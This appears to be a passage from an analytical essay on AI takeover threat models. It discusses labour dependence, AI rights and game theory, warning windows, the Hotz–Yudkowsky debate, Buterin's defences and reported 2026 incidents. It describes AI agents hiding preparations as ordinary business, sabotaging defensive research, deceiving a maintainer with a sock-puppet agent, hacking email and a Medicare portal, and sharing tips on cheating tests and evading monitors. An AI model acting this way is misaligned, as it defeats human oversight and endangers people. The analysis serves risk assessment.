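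Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and did what it told them. This might be possible a decade or more before robots could do all the work, though he hopes people would refuse. He thinks such a society would need far more than a thousand people because the jobs are so scattered. For example, if a mine in Chile breaks down, someone in Chile has to fix it.

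Even so, an AI would not need everyone. Twenty million workers are about one in 400 people alive today. Those workers would need others to grow their food and care for them, so the total needed would be higher. But an AI could still kill or abandon most of humanity and have enough people left to run its power stations. Its dependence on people is a much better argument against early extinction than against takeover or mass killing.

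An AI's need for human workers gives people power over it only if enough of them can refuse to work at the same time. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Millions of workers went on strike, many civil servants refused to obey him, and the coup collapsed within days. In February 1941, workers in and around Amsterdam went on strike against the persecution of Jews. The German occupiers needed Dutch labour too, but they used shootings and arrests to break the strike in about two days.

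Refusal would become harder to organise as the AI needed fewer workers. Cotra points out that once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, it could rely on a small group that it had threatened or won over. Everyone else could strike without affecting it. A strike by power workers could also cut power to hospitals and water pumps, so people might hesitate to start one even while it could succeed.

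They might do better to cut off the data centres directly, since there are not very many large ones. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports on 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Governments could find all the large sites but might not agree to switch them off, especially if armies and businesses relied on them. An AI could also have copies running elsewhere.

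### Could trade make peace worthwhile?

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think people could give AIs a reason to cooperate. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that people and AIs with different goals may each have reason to attack first. People can shut down or retrain an AI that has no legal rights, so the AI gains little by leaving them able to do it, and people have reason to disable an AI that might attack them.

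The table gives an example. The first number in each cell shows how good the outcome is for the AI, and the second shows how good it is for people.

| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| AI attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 from peace. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

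Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. An AI could then sell its work and use the payment to pursue its own goals. Each trade could be small, so neither side would risk much at first, and the benefits would grow as long as peace lasted. A right not to suffer would be less useful for this purpose, because it would give the AI nothing to trade with.

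Suppose that trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 5 for both sides. Each side now does better by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same. If p is the chance that people keep the peace, an AI that keeps it too can expect 5p, while one that attacks can expect 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Peace is better for the AI when p is greater than one half. Courts that enforced contracts fairly could help raise p, but an AI that distrusted people enough to put p below one half would still attack.

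The arrangement also depends on people having something worth buying. The theory of comparative advantage explains why an AI might trade with people even if it did every job better. Because its time would be limited, it could gain by leaving people the work where its advantage was smallest. But people might still not earn enough to live on. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but for most jobs their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

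Unlike horses, people own land, companies and power stations, and they could live on the income after their work lost its value. But they would need the AI to respect their property even when it could take it. In the example, if trade with people became worthless to the AI, the value of peace to it would fall back from 5 to 3, and attacking would again be the better choice. If people could no longer fight back, the AI would have even less to lose by attacking.

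Trade could also bring that point closer, because an AI could spend its earnings on robots and chip plants. People who expected this might break the agreement while they were still stronger, and an AI that expected them to break it would have a reason to attack first.

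## Does the lack of a sudden weapon make AI takeover less serious?

The first two steps of the sceptical argument are fairly sound. A superintelligence would probably have no sudden weapon, so its attack would take time and need human help, at least while people still run the power stations. The sceptic then infers that people could notice and stop the attack, and concludes that takeover is less serious than the warnings suggest.

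"Less serious" could mean that a takeover is less likely, slower, less harmful or easier to reverse. The sceptic's conclusion is mostly about likelihood, which is the hardest of the four to judge.

### Speed, harm and reversal

Without a sudden weapon, an AI would almost certainly take longer to seize control, because it would have to gather money, computers, allies and perhaps machines. But the takeover could still seem sudden if people didn't notice the preparations. If an AI spent two years quietly buying companies and a week using them against their customers, most people would think the takeover had lasted a week.

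An AI that could not kill everyone at once might leave many people alive, at least at first, so the minimum harm from a takeover is smaller. The maximum harm is the same, because an AI in full control could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, described a takeover that would not require a sudden weapon in a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026. AI systems would "call the shots", and even Donald Trump could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards, but counted it as the end of human self-determination even if nobody died.

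A slow takeover would be easier to reverse than a sudden one at first, but may be just as hard to reverse by the end. Early on, banks could freeze an account and police could seize a warehouse. But a slow change also gives people time to become dependent on it. A city could have banned cars in 1905 without much trouble, but a century later its suburbs, shops and ambulances relied on them. Christiano made a similar point about AI in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. He imagined people delegating all their work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees. Nobody else could do the work, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them, so eventually "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes".

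### The debate between Hotz and Yudkowsky

George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in August 2023. Hotz accepted that AI could improve itself and that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. He denied that an AI on a server farm could suddenly become clever enough to kill everyone with diamond nanobots. He called that an extraordinary claim and wanted extraordinary evidence for it.

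Yudkowsky replied that his argument didn't depend on such sudden progress. People would lose if AIs got far enough ahead of them, however long that took.

Hotz thought timing mattered a great deal, because it would tell people when to shut the AI down and give them time to solve the problem. He also thought politicians would reasonably ask whether they had one year, ten or a thousand. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would know exactly when dangerous AI was about to arrive. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer's response, agrees with Hotz that timing matters but criticises him for treating ignorance about the date as a reason to think dangerous AI was decades away.

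The next day, Hotz explained on his blog why he expected slow and predictable progress. He estimated that all the world's computers could perform 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is 10²¹ calculations per second) and all human brains 160,000. Computers would need about 16 doublings to catch up, which would take about 65 years at his rate of one doubling every four years.

This estimate now looks much too slow. The capacity of the most advanced AI data centres has been doubling in less than a year. If all computing power grew that fast, 16 doublings would take about 15 years. An AI might also need less computing power than all of humanity, since most people spend very little of their thinking on stopping AI.

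Hotz also expected machines to make the economy double about every two years. "Doubling every day would be scary", he wrote, but every two years sounded "awesome". At that rate, the economy would be 32 times as large after ten years and about 1,000 times as large after twenty. Growth that feels manageable each year could still leave people controlling a tiny share of the world's industry within a generation.

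Both men made concessions. Hotz agreed that people would be in trouble against minds billions of times smarter than them. He thought AI might surpass people at every task within ten years, although fifty would not surprise him. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not predict when AI would gain particular abilities, or in what order. He agreed that using a disease to kill literally everyone would be difficult. He still expected a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, but said that anyone who found this unbelievable could set it aside.

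Yudkowsky's concessions make sudden extinction look less certain, but the sceptical argument still fails because his main claim was about the gap in ability between AI and people. That claim is also incomplete, because it matters how quickly the gap opens. If it takes ten years, people would still be stronger than the AI for several of them and could use that time to limit what it controls. Hotz was right that this time is valuable, but he gave little reason to expect people to use it well.

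They also disagreed about whether AIs could unite against people. Hotz thought that rival AIs would be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma and would betray one another. Researchers had shown that certain simple programs can cooperate if they can read each other's code. Hotz was 99% sure that this would not work for complex systems under real time limits, and said he would never show his code to someone he was negotiating with. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 cooperated without proof that the others would do the same, but they had little to gain by betraying one another. If Hotz is right, a united attack is less likely. But he expected AIs to fight one another over resources instead, and it is hard to see why people would be safe during such a fight.

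### When would a warning come too late?

A simple model shows when extra time would save people. Let W be the warning window, the time between the first hostile step that people could notice and the point at which they can no longer reverse the outcome. Let D be the time from that first step until someone recognises the threat, and R the time people then need to stop it. They succeed if

D + R < W

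The table applies this to three invented cases.

| | Button | Build-up noticed early | Build-up noticed late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning window (W) | 0 | 18 months | 18 months |
| Time to notice (D) | Any | 6 months | 15 months |
| Time to respond (R) | Any | 9 months | 9 months |
| D + R | More than 0 | 15 months | 24 months |
| Result | AI wins | People win with 3 months to spare | AI wins 6 months before people are ready |

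In a scenario where people notice the build-up too late, the AI still has no sudden weapon, and its attack takes a year and a half and needs human help. The first two steps of the sceptical argument are true in this case, but the third, that people could notice the attack and stop it, is false because the AI's activities look like ordinary business. It leases buildings, buys chips and hires engineers, as thousands of companies do. Some people may see all the activity without recognising it as a threat.

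Slower progress alone might not solve this problem. If people notice an attack after a fraction f of the window has passed, they have (1 − f)W left and succeed only if R is shorter than that. In the late case, f is 15/18, or five-sixths. If the AI stayed hidden for the same share of a longer build-up, a nine-month response could stop it only if the build-up lasted more than 54 months. People could instead prepare a response that took less than three months.

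In this model, Hotz and Yudkowsky could also both be partly right. Slow growth makes the warning window longer, as Hotz hoped. But a larger gap in ability would make all three quantities worse for people, because the AI could hide its actions for longer, obstruct the response and finish its preparations sooner.

The lack of a button makes any one attempt less likely to succeed. If an 18-month build-up were equally likely to be discovered at any point, and people needed nine months to respond, they would stop half of all attempts, compared with none if the AI had a button. However, there could be many attempts. If people had a 90% chance of stopping each one, they would have a 35% chance of stopping all of ten independent attempts. The early failures would probably make people more careful, which should improve these odds.

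People can also recognise a threat and still fail to respond. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force, but Germany secretly trained pilots, partly under cover of civilian flying schools, and revealed its new air force in 1935. Britain and France did not force Germany to disarm in the more than four years before the war began, even though they were militarily stronger for part of that time.

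Gradual disempowerment does not fit the model. If people hand over control because AI does the work better, there may never be a hostile step to notice.

### Would extra time help defenders or a patient AI?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a strong case for the defenders in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the darker ending of the AI 2027 scenario, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons and then triggers them. Buterin objects that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay much the same, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

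Buterin gives a rough calculation for airborne disease. Better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid detection and quarantine by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so each case would lead to between 0.7 and 1 new cases, and an outbreak would stop growing or die out. But his full range is a 10- to 20-fold reduction, and at the lower end each measles case would still cause 1.2 to 1.8 others. The defences would work much better against less contagious diseases, but someone designing a weapon could aim for a highly contagious one.

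The defences would not have to save everyone to be useful. Buterin thinks that a high chance of a takeover attempt even partly failing could deter an AI that already had a powerful position. Deterrence would work less well on an AI that expected people to shut it down soon.

Buterin sets three conditions for these defences to work:

- Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security.
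- The AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- The AI must not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks governments can meet the local security condition if they make the right choices now. He expects cybersecurity to favour defenders eventually, because developers with very good AI could find flaws in their programs before releasing them. To help people resist manipulation, he wants them to have AI systems that run on their own devices, act in their interests and check what they read.

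*AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin argues that if these copies couldn't write secure software, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. At that speed, each copy of an attacking AI would do the equivalent of 1,800 years of thinking during a nine-month human response, but the laboratories and factories it needed would speed up far less.

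Whether defenders keep up also depends on how AI progress speeds up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI's power grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If the growth rate rises, a small lead can become a large one. Suppose an AI's ability is inversely proportional to the number of months before it makes a major breakthrough. An AI 20 months away is 1.2 times as capable as a rival 24 months away. After 18 months, they are two and six months away from it, and the leader is three times as capable.

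Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that in the scenario's darker ending, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. People therefore can't have the loyal AI systems that Buterin recommends. Abram Demski, another commenter, added that the best defensive technology would come from AIs allied with the attacker, and those AIs could fail to produce it or produce poor versions.

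Tom Davidson thought people might catch this kind of sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI missed a very good idea, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo doubted that this would persuade leaders who already trusted the AI, because they could easily mistake bad priorities for an honest difference of opinion. Davidson's test would still be easy to run, and it might work well on an AI only slightly better than the experts, though it would work less well on a superintelligence whose best ideas the experts could not have thought of.

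They also disagreed about how far behind the defenders could be without losing. Kokotajlo feared that a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson thought six months would matter little if the attacker needed years to build physical infrastructure. That seems right if the attacker needs a robot army, but a six-month lead in hacking could be decisive.

Kokotajlo accepted that Buterin's defences would be more likely to work if progress were slower, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his own scenario. Buterin thinks slowing down would reduce the risk. The main question is therefore whether the defenders would have AI they could trust. Without it, a patient AI could hide its aims until resistance was hopeless, and people might use the extra time to give it more responsibility.

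There is already evidence that AI can briefly hide what it is doing. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also hacked the maintainer's email, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*. The agent was trying to complete its assigned task, and its deception was discovered. The incident shows some of the skills that a patient AI would need, but it doesn't show that any AI has been hiding long-term aims.

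### Did people act on the warnings of 2026?

The real incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long people take to notice and respond. An OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a different portal, which held statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using documents that the government gave to parliament.

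| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

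OpenAI found the breach, which the agency had not detected, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. About a month later, it sent an email to an inbox for tips from the public. The news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. A three-month delay would be far too long in an emergency, but few people treated this as one. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen personal records.

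People would respond faster to an obviously dangerous attack, so an AI preparing a takeover would have good reason to make each step look minor.

After the breach, the government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and began an inquiry, which will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies missed the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). It also set up a taskforce and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. These are sensible responses, but the law will come at least six months after the breach.

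An earlier incident took even longer to become public. For about two months, OpenAI's agents treated a little-used German programming wiki as a message board, sharing tips on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to find a backup. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

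The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models within 15 days, or two days in the worst cases, but no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. Investigators also depend on the company for access. OpenAI limited the outside review of the Hugging Face attack to about a week of activity, which excluded a separate, longer break-in to its own systems. Detection may also become harder, because OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer Astra model revealed much less about possible misbehaviour.

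On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing such cases, together with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). It disclosed four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Publishing these cases helps other people recognise similar behaviour, but a company can report only the incidents it finds.

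The US government's main response was also voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The deadline for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls is 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist. They will also need time to find any problems.

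Christiano began the Toronto lectures by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", for reasons that do not depend on a sudden weapon. He called the chance "something like a coin flip" if companies developed AI as fast as they could, and hoped that governments would lower it by slowing them down. This is one expert's judgement, but Christiano has led AI safety work at both OpenAI and the US government's AI Safety Institute.

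A week later, in an interview for Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of takeover within the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He doubted that companies and governments were ready to notice when things began to go wrong and respond properly. He also warned that slowing down could be risky even after someone had noticed a problem, because security at the leading companies is too weak to keep others from stealing a powerful system or the methods for building it. A company that saw its own AI becoming dangerous might therefore be afraid to stop.
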